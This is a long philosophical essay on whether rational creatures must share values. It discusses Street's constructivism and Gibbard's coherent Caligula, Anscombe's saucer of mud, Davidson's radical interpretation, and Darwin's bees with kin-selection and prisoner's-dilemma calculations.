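Street doesn't think that these arguments succeed. In her view, something is a reason for a person if his judgement that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgements about reasons. Caligula judges that a prisoner's pain is a reason to torture him. Nothing else Caligula values counts against this judgement, and he has made no factual mistake, so the judgement survives. Guardo writes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that, as a consequence, an ideally coherent Caligula with conclusive reasons to torture people for fun is entirely possible.

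Street makes this easier to accept by asking what such a being would be like. A human tyrant usually cares about other things too. He may want admiration, love somebody, or feel ashamed of what he has done. His cruelty conflicts with some of these, so by his own standards he may well have reason to stop, even if he doesn't realise it. Removing every such conflict would mean removing most of what makes him recognisably human. How closely people with psychopathy approach this is an empirical question. Street doesn't expect to meet an ideally coherent Caligula. She holds that human beings have similar reasons because of contingent similarities between them, including "the existence of a shared human nature".

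She also points out that we would have reason to stop him. Officers of his own guard killed the historical Caligula. On Street's theory, his conduct gave them reason to do so if it harmed things they valued, whether or not he valued those things. As with Williams's cruel man, we can condemn the imaginary Caligula and lock him up without claiming that he has a reason to stop. But we must also admit that he has reason to resist us. Realists find that admission intolerable, though making it would not put the prisoners in more danger.

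### Too many reasons and too few

Many philosophers take Caligula to be a counterexample to constructivism. According to *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, a familiar complaint is that the view allows both too many reasons and too few. It implies that Caligula has a reason to torture people, though he seems to have none. It may also imply that a passer-by who could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything has no reason to do so, if he doesn't judge that he has one and nothing else he values implies that he does.

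Street accepts both results, and her opponents can't refute her merely by repeating that the results are wrong. Still, most people are more confident that the passer-by has a reason to save the child than they are about any theory of reasons. Street can try to explain that confidence as a product of people's own concern for children, much as she could explain away the intuition about future Tuesdays.

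The theory also has trouble with people who are much less coherent than Caligula. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a café customer who judges both that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. Street says that two judgements in open conflict are not genuine judgements, so neither can create a reason. The customer then seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are cheap and nourishing. Most people would say she has some reason to choose each and is wrong only to think that either is required.

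A consistent person's values may determine fewer of his reasons than Street's view requires. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden 2018) describes Igor, who lives in a culture of honour and has just been insulted. Igor seems to have a reason to issue a challenge, but Street's principle covers only the necessary means to what he values, and a challenge isn't strictly necessary. He could instead humiliate his opponent in some ingenious way, or persuade his neighbours that honour is really about respect for the law. This objection applies less to Caligula. If he values all suffering, he values this prisoner's suffering, and he doesn't need to show that torturing the prisoner is the only way to reach some further goal.

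Walden's remedy is to let the habits of thought a person absorbs from his society help determine his reasons. Igor's habits keep him from seriously considering the clever alternatives, so a challenge really is necessary for him. This might give constructivists some of the moral reasons they seem to lack, because a person brought up not to consider stealing ordinarily has no reason to steal. But Walden admits that professional burglars can train themselves out of such habits, and Gibbard's Caligula may never have had them.

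### Whether our own values could have won the lottery

Realists, unlike Street, can say that Caligula is simply wrong about what matters. Street replies in *Objectivity and Truth* (2016) that they have no good reason to think they are better placed to know this than he is. Caligula is one of many "ideally coherent eccentrics", her name for imagined agents who have strange values but are consistent and make no factual errors. Another cares above all about counting blades of grass. There are countless such systems of values, and different causes might have led us to hold any of them. A realist who believes that at most a few of these systems are true has to explain why hers would be one of them. If she answers that she just sees that cruelty is bad, Caligula can reply in the same way that he just sees that it is good. Street compares her to someone who insists that she has won the New York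 Lottery when her only evidence is that she bought a ticket. Street concludes that if there are independent truths about value, we have probably missed them, just as Caligula has.

The argument requires that more than one system of values can be coherent. If Korsgaard were right that every standpoint leads to valuing humanity, an ideally coherent Caligula would be impossible, and his values would not be among the coherent alternatives. The argument is more threatening to realists who admit that he is possible.

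Chappell replies that the lottery comparison gets the probabilities wrong. We give every ticket in a lottery the same chance of winning because we know how the draw works. The truth about value was not chosen by a random draw, so we need not treat every coherent system of values as equally likely to be correct. Chappell thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad in itself than that it is good in itself. Someone who was equally sure before the draw that ticket number 139583923 would win would be crazy, but we can say so because we know that the draw is fair. Street would find it harder to say, since on her view a person who consistently favoured that number might not be making any mistake.

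Chappell accepts that realists must consider themselves lucky to have their values, but distinguishes two kinds of luck. A person who guesses an answer correctly is lucky to be right, and she shouldn't trust her next guess. A person who narrowly escaped being brainwashed is lucky to be able to think clearly, but that gives her no reason to distrust her thinking now.

This defends realists against the charge that their confidence is incoherent, but it gives them no answer to Caligula, who could assign an equally high probability to the view that suffering is good. Chappell admits that the two positions have the same form and says that Caligula's is wrong in substance. Parfit thought it unreasonable to ask for more. He compared Street to a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about the correct time. Nobody could meet that demand, even if the clock were right.

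Street's argument also assumes that people should give up a view once they see that it is probably false. Guardo argues that this causes trouble for her because she thinks reasons for belief, like reasons for action, depend on a person's standpoint. He imagines Shannon, who follows the evidence except when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. If despairing of all her values would have that effect, she may have no reason to do so. Guardo doesn't think this helps actual realists much, since they accept ordinary standards of evidence.

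By those standards, the mere possibility of Caligula is weak evidence against anyone's values. A person has no reason to distrust a clock just because they can imagine one showing a different time, but they would have a reason if they learned that whoever set it neither knew nor cared what time it was. Street therefore needs a claim about where human values came from, and she appeals to natural selection.

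## A man who wants a saucer of mud

Most people think they can see what attracts Gibbard's Caligula to torture. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man whose desire is harmless but much harder to understand. He says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. Anscombe thought they would keep asking whether the mud stands for something, whether he enjoys the feel of it, or whether he wants something to call his own, however worthless. Any of these would help explain his desire. But he might reject them all and add that, since philosophers say anything can be an object of desire, he needn't explain what is desirable about mud. Anscombe called that reply "fair nonsense".

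She held that when someone acts for a reason, his explanation has to end in a "desirability characterisation", a description that shows what is good about the thing he wants. In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling gives the example of a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow. We can still ask what he wants the cow for. If he answers that any farm like his could do with one, it would be absurd to ask why he wants something he could do with.

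The farmer may be wrong about the cow, and a man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rash is probably wrong too. His desire still makes sense, because health is worth having. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) explains that Anscombe accepted that people can be mistaken about whether a thing has the good they see in it, but the good "must really be one of the many forms of good".

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and silence doesn't bother him. Quinn used the example to attack the theory that a desire is merely a state that, together with a person's beliefs, disposes him to act. The man has such a state, but Quinn thought it gave him no reason to turn on a radio. Street could agree, because the man doesn't judge that he has a reason. If he came to judge that every silent radio gave him a reason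 to turn it on, and nothing else he valued counted against this, Street would have to say that he had one, while Quinn would still want to know what he saw in turning on radios.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot asked a similar question about moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes her example of someone who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and praises others for doing so. Foot argued that this can't be a moral belief unless something connects hand-clasping with human good or harm. She compared moral belief with pride. A man recovering from a stroke might be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, but without some background like that, nobody could make sense of his pride.

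Philosophers call the thesis behind these examples the guise of the good. In Gregory's formulation, people desire to act only in ways they believe to be good in some respect. The wording "in some respect" allows for a smoker who wants a cigarette while believing that he would be much better off without it. Caligula easily fits the thesis if torture gives him pleasure or a sense of power. If he gets neither and simply wants people to suffer, his desire starts to resemble the wish for mud.

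Even ordinary desires may not fit the thesis. Gosling imagines walking around a small town on holiday, looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If asked what the good of breakfast is, he can answer that he enjoys it or that it keeps him going through the morning. But he had never thought about this before, so it can't be the reason he set out. He just always has breakfast. Anscombe had set aside things that people do for no particular reason, such as sticking out their tongue at a hostess, but Gosling's case is different because he is reasoning about how to get what he wants.

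Perhaps breakfast seems intelligible mainly because so many people eat it. If everyone in a village took a saucer of mud each morning, the villagers might find the question about mud as strange as Gosling's traveller finds the question about breakfast. Anscombe could reply that the traveller can at least say something good about breakfast when asked. But Gosling points out that "What's the good of it?" can be a request for the reasoning that led someone to act or a demand that he justify his aim. A man who can't justify his aim has given it little thought, but it doesn't follow that he has reasoned badly.

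### Wanting something because it is bad

Some people seem to want things because they are bad. In *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin (2023) names Rosalind Hursthouse, Kieran Setiya, Michael Stocker and David Velleman as critics of the guise of the good thesis, and suggests that they find its picture of human action too straightforward.

Anscombe anticipated the objection. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's Satan says, "Evil, be thou my good." She asked what Satan saw as good about evil, and answered for him that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. Velleman complained that this makes Satan a lover of the good at heart.

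Augustine, in his *Confessions*, recalls stealing pears with other boys when he had better ones at home. They threw most of the pears to the pigs, and he says he loved the wrongdoing itself. But he also suggests that he enjoyed a sham freedom in getting away with something forbidden, and that he would never have done it alone. Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine’s Pear Theft*, notes that scholars since Aquinas have usually thought Augustine explains the theft by some good he saw in it. But according to Schmid, Augustine gives two such explanations, which seem to exclude each other.

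Taliaferro and Knuths, who defend the thesis, quote the American political adviser Steve Bannon: "Darkness is good. Dick Cheney. Darth Vader. Satan. That's power." Bannon names power, which many people want, even though he sounds as if he is praising evil.

In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz distinguishes two cases that critics of the guise of the good might have in mind. Someone might do a bad thing because he thinks its badness is a reason to do it, or the features that make it bad might motivate him without his thinking that they count in its favour. For example, a boy may skip school more eagerly because his teachers forbid it, yet not think that the ban is a reason to stay away. Raz accepts that the second case can occur, but he still defends the guise of the good.

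Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, expects an exchange of such examples to end in stalemate. Defenders can nearly always suggest that a wrongdoer was after excitement, liberty or power, and critics can insist that he had no such aim. Oderberg instead derives the thesis from a theory of goodness, according to which whatever satisfies a living thing's natural appetites is good for it. Human beings have natural appetites for knowledge and friendship as well as for food. But this theory seems to imply that mud would be good for a creature with a natural appetite for mud. Such a creature could pursue everything under the guise of the good and share hardly any of our values. To rule out such a creature, a defender would have to show that any creature capable of wanting anything must recognise the goods that humans recognise, and examples about humans can't show that.

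A limit on what counts as good also doesn't give every human being a reason to be moral. By 1972 Foot had concluded that morality gives reasons only to people who have certain desires, such as a desire to help others, and that a person can lack these without being irrational. She thought that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules can be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency", since he could know why cruelty is wrong and not care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she never gave up her view that facts about human life determine what morality is about.

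### Davidson's interpreter

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had a more ambitious argument, meant to show that anything with values must share many of ours. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he asks how an interpreter could understand a stranger without already knowing anything about the stranger's language, beliefs or desires, which he calls radical interpretation. He wants to find out what has to be true of a person for anyone to understand him, and doesn't claim that people really learn languages this way.

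The interpreter has to work out what the stranger believes, what he wants and what his words mean, and can't finish any of these tasks before starting the others. To infer a belief from a sentence the stranger accepts, the interpreter must know what the sentence means, and to infer a desire from a choice the stranger makes, the interpreter must know what the stranger expects to come of it. Different combinations of beliefs, desires and meanings would lead to the same behaviour, so the interpreter can't identify the right combination from behaviour alone.

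The interpreter therefore has to make some assumptions. Davidson thinks the interpreter must assume that the stranger is largely consistent and responds to his surroundings much as the interpreter would. This is the principle of charity, and Davidson applies it to desires as well as beliefs. He holds that a person's beliefs and desires are about the things that cause them, so the interpreter can identify what they are about only by finding things that affect both people and assuming that they affect both in similar ways.

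Davidson then argues that nobody can interpret a stranger without charity, and that we have no separate idea of what beliefs and desires are "really" like to check our interpretations against. He concludes that creatures with thoughts "necessarily share their leading values with us".

### One choice with two explanations

Suppose someone offers the stranger a red ticket or a blue one. The red ticket wins a gold coin if it rains tomorrow and a saucer of mud if it stays dry. The blue ticket wins the mud if it rains and the coin if it stays dry. He takes the red ticket.

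The obvious explanation is that he wants the coin and expects rain. If he values the coin at 1 and the mud at 0, and thinks rain has a probability of 0.8, the expected value of the red ticket is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and that of the blue ticket is 0.2. But he might instead value the mud at 1 and the coin at 0, and think rain has a probability of 0.2. The expected value of the red ticket is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and that of the blue ticket is still 0.2.

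In general, if *p* is the probability he gives to rain, *c* the value of the coin and *m* the value of the mud, the red ticket is better than the blue one by (2*p* − 1)(*c* − *m*). Swapping both the probabilities and the values reverses the sign of each bracket, so the product stays the same.

The principle of charity lets the interpreter choose between these explanations. If the stranger can see black clouds overhead, the interpreter assumes that he expects rain, as anyone would, and infers that he wants the coin. The interpreter could instead assume that the stranger prefers gold to mud, and infer that he expects rain. Either assumption is enough, but the one about the weather doesn't require them to share any values. If the stranger saw the black clouds and took the blue ticket, the interpreter would again assume that he expected rain, and conclude that he wanted the mud.

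The example also makes the interpreter's problem look harder than it is, because it contains only one choice. The interpreter could offer the coin or the mud outright and see which the stranger takes. Davidson borrows a general method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who looked for an event that a person considers as likely as not. Suppose the stranger prefers the coin to the mud but doesn't care whether he wins the coin on heads and the mud on tails or the other way round. He must then think heads and tails equally likely. The interpreter can use bets on the toss to measure how much he values other things, and then use those values to work out how likely he thinks other events are. The method requires the stranger's choices to be consistent but puts no limit on what he may want. Davidson himself says it demands rationality in the pattern of a person's values, not in "his particular and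 ultimate values".

But Ramsey assumed that the interpreter knows what the options mean to the stranger. The interpreter may see mud where the stranger sees earth from an ancestor's grave. Davidson therefore begins with sentences the interpreter can't yet understand, and assumes only that the interpreter can tell which of two sentences the stranger would rather have true.

Davidson takes his next step from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, news has no value to someone who is already certain of it. So the value of learning that a sentence is true and the value of learning that it is false, each weighted by its probability, must average to zero. Davidson says he might be equally glad to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. Suppose each piece of good news is worth 1. If he is 99 per cent sure that there will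 be no war, learning that there will be one must be worth −99. If he gives himself a 1 per cent chance of finding a quarter, learning that he won't find one is worth only about −0.01. An interpreter who knew these values could therefore calculate how likely Davidson thought each outcome was.

Davidson also explains how patterns of preference could reveal which of the stranger's words mean "not" and "and". The interpreter can then start to connect sentences with the world. If the stranger becomes confident that a sentence is true whenever it rains nearby, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

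### Does the stranger have to share our values?

This procedure clearly relies on agreement about logic and the weather, but it is much harder to see where it relies on agreement about what is worth having. Once the interpreter understands the stranger's sentences, he can learn from them what the stranger wants, and nothing so far rules out that the stranger wants mud.

Davidson says there is pressure towards agreement in preferences too, but he allows that preferences may depart further from what we count as rational than beliefs can. He even describes an interpreter who has to translate a sentence the stranger believes and wants to be true into one the interpreter believes but hates. For example, a torturer and his prisoner could both believe the sentence "The prisoner is in pain," while the torturer wants it to be true and the prisoner hates it.

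A defender of Davidson could answer that the interpreter has been assuming some shared values. A stranger who didn't care whether his beliefs fitted the evidence, or whether his actions served his aims, would be impossible to interpret, and Davidson counts such norms of rationality among a person's values. Many ordinary concepts also depend on human interests. It is hard to see how someone could have the concept of poison without any idea of harm. But this requires only that the stranger be rational in the thin sense and understand what harms people. Like Kant's poisoner, he could know what poison is as well as a physician does without wanting to prevent the harm.

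Davidson expected more agreement than this. He accepted a version of the convergence claim, limited to people who fully understand one another. He argued that any difference not due to ignorance or confusion is inexplicable, and that finding an inexplicable difference is a sign of bad interpretation.

But a difference in values can have a cause other than ignorance or confusion. Davidson himself mentions research on people with severe damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotional responses. They accurately notice a sudden loud noise but don't show the usual emotional response to it. A missing reaction is far from a coherent set of rival values, but the brain damage explains how these people differ from others without implying that they are mistaken about the noise.

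Even if interpretation did require shared values, creatures with radically different values might still exist without our ever being able to recognise them. A codebreaker who assumes that a message is in English will fail if it is in a language he has never heard of, but the message still means something. Davidson rejects this argument, saying that a creature we couldn't understand even in principle would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'". On his view the comparison fails because a coded message has an author who already knows what it means, whereas having thoughts is nothing more than fitting the kind of pattern that an interpreter looks for.

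Much then depends on what we could understand "in principle", since real interpreters often give up too soon. Davidson retells the travel writer Bruce Chatwin's story that Darwin took the speech of the people he met in Patagonia for a series of grunts. Thomas Bridges, a missionary there, later found that their language had a complex structure and a huge vocabulary.

Creatures might understand each other even if no human ever managed to learn their language. If they planned hunts by talking, it would be strange to deny that they had thoughts. Davidson would probably say that a language good enough for planning hunts must have a structure that a patient human could learn. He may be right, but the language would be learnable mainly because the creatures reasoned consistently and talked about animals that humans could see too. What they ultimately wanted from the hunt would matter much less.

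Most enemies whose goals we understand are not counterexamples to Davidson's view. A general might besiege a city because he wants its grain, its bridge and a triumph at home. The defenders understand him well, partly because they want food, safety and honour too. The two sides share many final values and are fighting over who gets what.

Now suppose he cares only that the city should cease to exist. He eats, sleeps and looks after his troops only because he must in order to destroy it, and he expects no satisfaction when it is gone. The defenders could still translate his dispatches and work out that he will poison the wells before he attacks. To do so they have to share his beliefs about wells and soldiers and follow his reasoning, but they don't have to share his aim. If he is possible, then thinking creatures need not share final values, though they may still have to share many beliefs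 and standards of reasoning.

Davidson could reply that the defenders have probably misread the general, and that he must hate the city for some old injury. This would almost certainly be a better guess about a real general. But the defenders could test it by looking for the injury and seeing whether he would accept an apology or compensation. If he refused everything and went on planning as carefully as before, they would have good grounds for giving up the guess. If they then asked him what would be good about the city's ceasing to exist, he would have no better answer than the man who wants a saucer of mud. Anscombe would say that his desire remained unintelligible. The defenders would still know what he wanted, though, and Davidson's argument was supposed to show that they couldn't know this unless he shared their leading values.

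## Bees that think it a duty to kill their brothers

A general who only wants a city to cease to exist is hard to believe in, partly because nothing explains how he came to want it. It is much easier to explain why a creature might want to kill its brothers. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874) that if people were reared under precisely the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". He thought mothers would also try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

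The remark is part of Darwin's theory of conscience. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. Hunger or fear can briefly overpower a social instinct, but these feelings soon pass and leave only a faint memory, while the social instinct is always present. An animal that could remember and compare its past actions would then feel dissatisfied at having given in to them. Language would let the community tell its members what it expected, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

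Suppose a clever worker bee is hungry and lets a drone, a male bee, escape while she feeds. Later she remembers him and feels that she ought to have killed him. On Darwin's theory she has a conscience, and it troubles her because she spared her brother. Darwin compared the moral sense with the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things.

According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *The Times* condemned Darwin's theory for undermining the foundations of social order, and the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. Darwin replied that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. This hardly answers her objection, since a practice can benefit a community and still wrong the members it kills.

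The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted this because he believed many human societies had controlled their populations by killing baby girls. A better reply is that a superior bee who cares only about the colony will prefer a milder method only when it works at least as well. She will want mildness for its own sake only if she already minds her brothers' deaths, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that she does.

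### Why workers destroy each other's eggs

Darwin could only say that the killing was useful to the community. Biologists can now explain it more exactly with the theory of kin selection, which William Hamilton developed in the 1960s. An animal can spread copies of its genes by reproducing or by helping relatives that carry the same genes. Its relatedness to another animal is the chance that a gene picked at random from it is also in the other animal because of shared descent.

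Female honeybees develop from fertilised eggs, and males, called drones, from unfertilised ones. A drone therefore has no father and carries one set of genes, while a worker has two, one from her mother, the queen, and one from her father. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, so a colony could raise both the queen's sons, who are the workers' brothers, and the workers' own sons.

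A worker gets half her genes from the queen, and her brother has an even chance of sharing each of those. He shares none of the genes she got from her father, so her relatedness to him is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A worker's relatedness to a sister's son depends on her relatedness to the sister. The sister has an even chance of sharing any gene that the worker got from the queen. If they have the same father, the sister also shares every gene that the worker got from him, because a drone passes his single set of genes to every daughter. If the queen mated with *k* drones who fathered equal numbers of workers, the chance of a shared father is 1/*k*. Relatedness to a sister is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/*k*, or 1/4 + 1/(2*k*). The sister passes half of her genes to her son, so the worker's relatedness to him is 1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

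| Drones the queen mated with | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to a brother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Once *k* exceeds 2, a worker spreads more copies of her genes by destroying other workers' eggs and helping to raise the queen's sons. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more drones, and honeybee workers do eat most of each other's eggs. Each worker would still gain most from a son of her own, because her relatedness to him is 1/2, but the other workers gain from destroying her eggs.

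By this calculation, workers have an evolutionary reason to kill their nephews to make room for their brothers, so it doesn't explain why they kill their brothers, as Darwin described. They do this late in the season, when the drones are eating the colony's honey and have few young queens left to mate with. A drone that never mates passes on none of the genes he shares with the workers, however closely related they are.

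Whether egg-eating helps a worker spread her genes depends on how often the queen mated, not on what dying is like for the victim. So we have no reason to expect natural selection to produce concern for everyone who can suffer. But bees don't calculate relatedness, and the formula explains only why workers with a tendency to eat eggs left more copies of their genes. It can't show what an intelligent descendant would think of that tendency on reflection. Human parents can learn that kin selection explains their devotion to their children and still refuse to give a nephew a job he doesn't deserve. An intelligent bee might also reject her instinct, or she might endorse it. The number of drones her mother mated with would give her a reason to do either only if she cared about spreading her genes. Evolved creatures don't have to care about that, as most people who use contraception show.

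### Street's dilemma for realists

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, allows for this gap between instinct and reflection by distinguishing considered judgements from more basic tendencies, such as whatever pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks. Natural selection shaped those tendencies directly and human judgements only indirectly, and people can reject a tendency once they notice it. She claims only that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have differed in loosely corresponding ways. If we had evolved more like lions, a man might often feel that the situation demanded killing another man's children, and their mother might not hold it against him. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might regard our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community.

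Street's evidence is that people across cultures tend to make judgements that would have helped their ancestors to reproduce, such as that they have more obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay someone who has treated them well. The opposite judgements, for example that a person's kindness is a reason to harm him, are easy to state but are not among the most widely held. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

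She then asks realists how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value they believe in. If they say there is no relation, then relying on our evolved values to find those truths is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course, because we could succeed only by luck.

Realists may answer that we can correct for selection's influence by reflecting on our values. Street replies that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, and if selection led most of them away from the truth, the ones we use to correct the rest are just as suspect. An intelligent bee would have the same problem, because her duty to kill her brothers would pass if she tested it against her devotion to the colony.

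Realists can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognised truths about value. Parfit suggested to Street that an ability to respond to reasons might have helped humans as speed helped cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. In her explanation, ancestors who thought they should look after their children left more children because they looked after them, whether or not the thought was true. An animal that overlooks a fire may burn to death, but it is unclear how overlooking an independent truth about value would have harmed it. Street adds that the truth hypothesis can't explain why people also have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse, a tendency many people now think is unjustified.

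Realists have defended both answers. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the hypothesis about recognising truths are flawed. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma whether we suppose a certain normative claim is true or false. If he is right, evolution gives them no new reason to worry. But a bee could also start by supposing that only the colony matters. As with Chappell's reply to the lottery argument, realists might show that their own confidence is coherent without showing the bee why hers is misplaced.

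Pain is probably the realists' best example, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street considers two definitions of pain. On the first, pain is a sensation that someone could enjoy. She imagines a patient with a broken leg whose medicine makes him enjoy it, and she finds it implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. On the second, pain is a sensation that the sufferer is inclined to avoid, so its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude.

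Realists need not be troubled by the second possibility. They can say that agony is bad partly because the sufferer dislikes it, and deny only that its badness depends on anyone's *judging* it to be bad. Parfit held much the same view. Humans and bees might then agree on at least one truth, that a drone's agony is bad for the drone. But his sisters could accept this and still see no reason to spare him, just as Gibbard's Caligula can understand why his prisoners want the torture to end and see no reason to stop it.

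A critic might say that Street's own theory also rests on values that evolution has distorted. She answers by imagining an alien whose values are entirely different from ours but who reaches Street's conclusion from the same considerations. An intelligent bee, for example, could agree that truths about value depend on the attitudes of creatures who value things and still go on killing her brothers.

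### What any social species might agree on

People who expect convergence can appeal to evolution too. Intelligent social creatures anywhere will have to cooperate, and some rules for cooperating work better than others. Suppose two animals repeatedly face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can either help or cheat. Each gets 3 if both help and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the helper gets 0. In a single meeting, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

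Now suppose that after every meeting there is a probability *p* that they will meet again. Each helps until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. An animal that always helps can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *p*). An animal that cheats straight away gets 5 once and 1 at every later meeting, which adds up to 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Helping is at least as good if

3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*).

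Multiplying both sides by (1 − *p*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At 0.5, both policies are worth 6. If *p* is 0.9, helping is worth 30 and cheating 14.

This calculation doesn't depend on the animals' species, so it gives us some reason to expect that intelligent bees, or creatures on another planet, would value keeping faith and punishing cheats. But they might never develop these values, because mutual cheating is also stable. If one animal always cheats, the other gets 0 by helping and 1 by cheating. Where cooperation does develop, the animals may agree about means rather than ends. Murderers in a gang need to trust one another, and a physician and a poisoner both want a well-stocked pharmacy.

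The calculation also assumes that the victim can retaliate, but drones have no sting. If a worker can exploit a drone at every meeting without retaliation, she gets 5 each time instead of the 3 she would get by helping him. With *p* at 0.9, exploiting him is worth 50 in total and helping him 30, and no value of *p* makes helping the better choice.

Some victims can retaliate only a little. If the victim can reduce the cheat's later payoffs only to *r*, rather than to 1, then *p* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − *r*) to sustain cooperation. When *r* is 2.5, this threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When *r* is 3, it reaches 1, so the two would have to keep meeting forever. If *r* is higher, the threat can't sustain cooperation at all.

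Other members of the group could punish the cheat on the victim's behalf, but they would need a motive, such as concern for the victim or fear of being next. Workers can kill drones without this fear, because no worker will become a drone. Most people think it is wrong to hurt a baby, who can't retaliate either, so their morality must have some source besides the fear of retaliation. Darwin would have said that source was sympathy, but he thought that social animals extend it only to members of their own community. The bees' treatment of their brothers suggests that social animals need not extend it even to everyone in it.

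The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse wrote an essay asking whether rape is wrong on Andromeda. Ruse regards human morality as an adaptation with no justification outside biology, so he can't answer by appealing to a moral law that holds throughout the universe. The answer depends largely on what happens on Andromeda. If the creatures there mate by force but neither sex minds, a human who condemns rape because it violates the victim's will could say that nothing wrong has happened, without changing her standards. The Andromedans' values conflict with ours only if the victims resist and suffer and everyone else considers this perfectly proper. In that case, the Andromedans' need to cooperate might not help the victims, unless the victims could retaliate or withhold something the others needed.

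*Meta-Humans and Metanoia* (Kracher, 2006) mentions Ruse's essay. Kracher thinks that imaginary aliens can teach us about our own conduct only if the story is detailed enough for us to understand their choices and they could exist in a universe at least very nearly like ours. He objects to the sinless aliens in C. S. Lewis's novels because he thinks evolution could not have produced them. The bees Darwin imagined are more plausible products of evolution, since real colonies already behave as Darwin described.

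Darwin's bees do worse on the first condition, because he didn't describe how intelligent bees would live. Perhaps a mind like ours can develop only during a long childhood among others. If so, a worker might grow up talking and playing with her brothers, and find it much harder to kill them in the autumn. That would be a reason to doubt that bees who think this killing a duty are likely to evolve. But it wouldn't help Kant, because his claim about the moral law covers even bees that we can only imagine.

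### Would the bees contradict us?

Suppose intelligent bees exist, and their moralists teach that killing one's brothers is a duty. Humans say such killing is wrong. The two groups seem to contradict each other, but they do so only if the bees' word that we translate as "duty" means the same as the English word.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When its inhabitants call this liquid "water", they are not mistaken, because their word refers to that liquid and not to H₂O. Some realists think moral words work similarly. According to Richard Boyd, a word refers, roughly, to whatever causes people over time to say mostly true things with it. If one property does this for the bees' moral word and a different property does it for ours, the words refer to different properties,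 and both groups can be right.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth to show that this is implausible. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) describes their example as two very similar planets on which different properties regulate the use of moral words. In the philosopher Robbie Williams's more detailed version, people on Utilitas blame anyone who fails to produce as much pleasure as possible, and people on Kantopia blame anyone who acts in a way they couldn't will as a general law. Horgan and Timmons expect us to think that the people on the two planets disagree about what is right, and that at least one side is mistaken. But they would have nothing to disagree about if their moral words just referred to different properties.

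Street cites their work when she describes two communities "talking past each other" about what is good. She says a genuine realist must hold that the communities may really disagree, and that a fact independent of both settles who is right.

Dogramaci thinks that Street's evolutionary argument, like her lottery argument, depends on our disagreeing with creatures like the bees, because other creatures' values make ours less likely to be true only if they contradict ours. If the bees mean something different by "duty", their beliefs about it can be true without ours being false. He admits that he has no firm intuition about whether we would disagree with such creatures.

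He proposes that each community's moral words correctly apply to roughly the things the community applies them to. An Aztec who calls it permissible to cut out a victim's heart and an ancient Egyptian who calls it impermissible might both be right, because they have different concepts of permission. This doesn't require relativism, just as relativism isn't needed to explain why the Aztecs said true things about avocados and the Egyptians said nothing about them.

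Relativists think that claims about reasons are partly about somebody's moral framework. Dogramaci thinks that a community's practices help determine what its word "reason" means, but that its claims about reasons are not about those practices. Similarly, the truth of the sentence "Snow is white" depends on what its words mean in English, but the sentence is about snow. Unlike Street, Dogramaci can therefore say that Caligula has no reason to torture anyone, whatever he values. Dogramaci can also say that the bees act wrongly, even though their moralists speak the truth when they use their own word.

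A critic might reply that we could have ended up with the wrong moral concepts, which seems just as alarming as having the wrong beliefs. Dogramaci answers that when we ask which concepts are right, we are already using our own concept of rightness, and he doesn't think there is a deeper one. He accepts that this answer is complacent, and an intelligent bee could be equally complacent about her own concepts.

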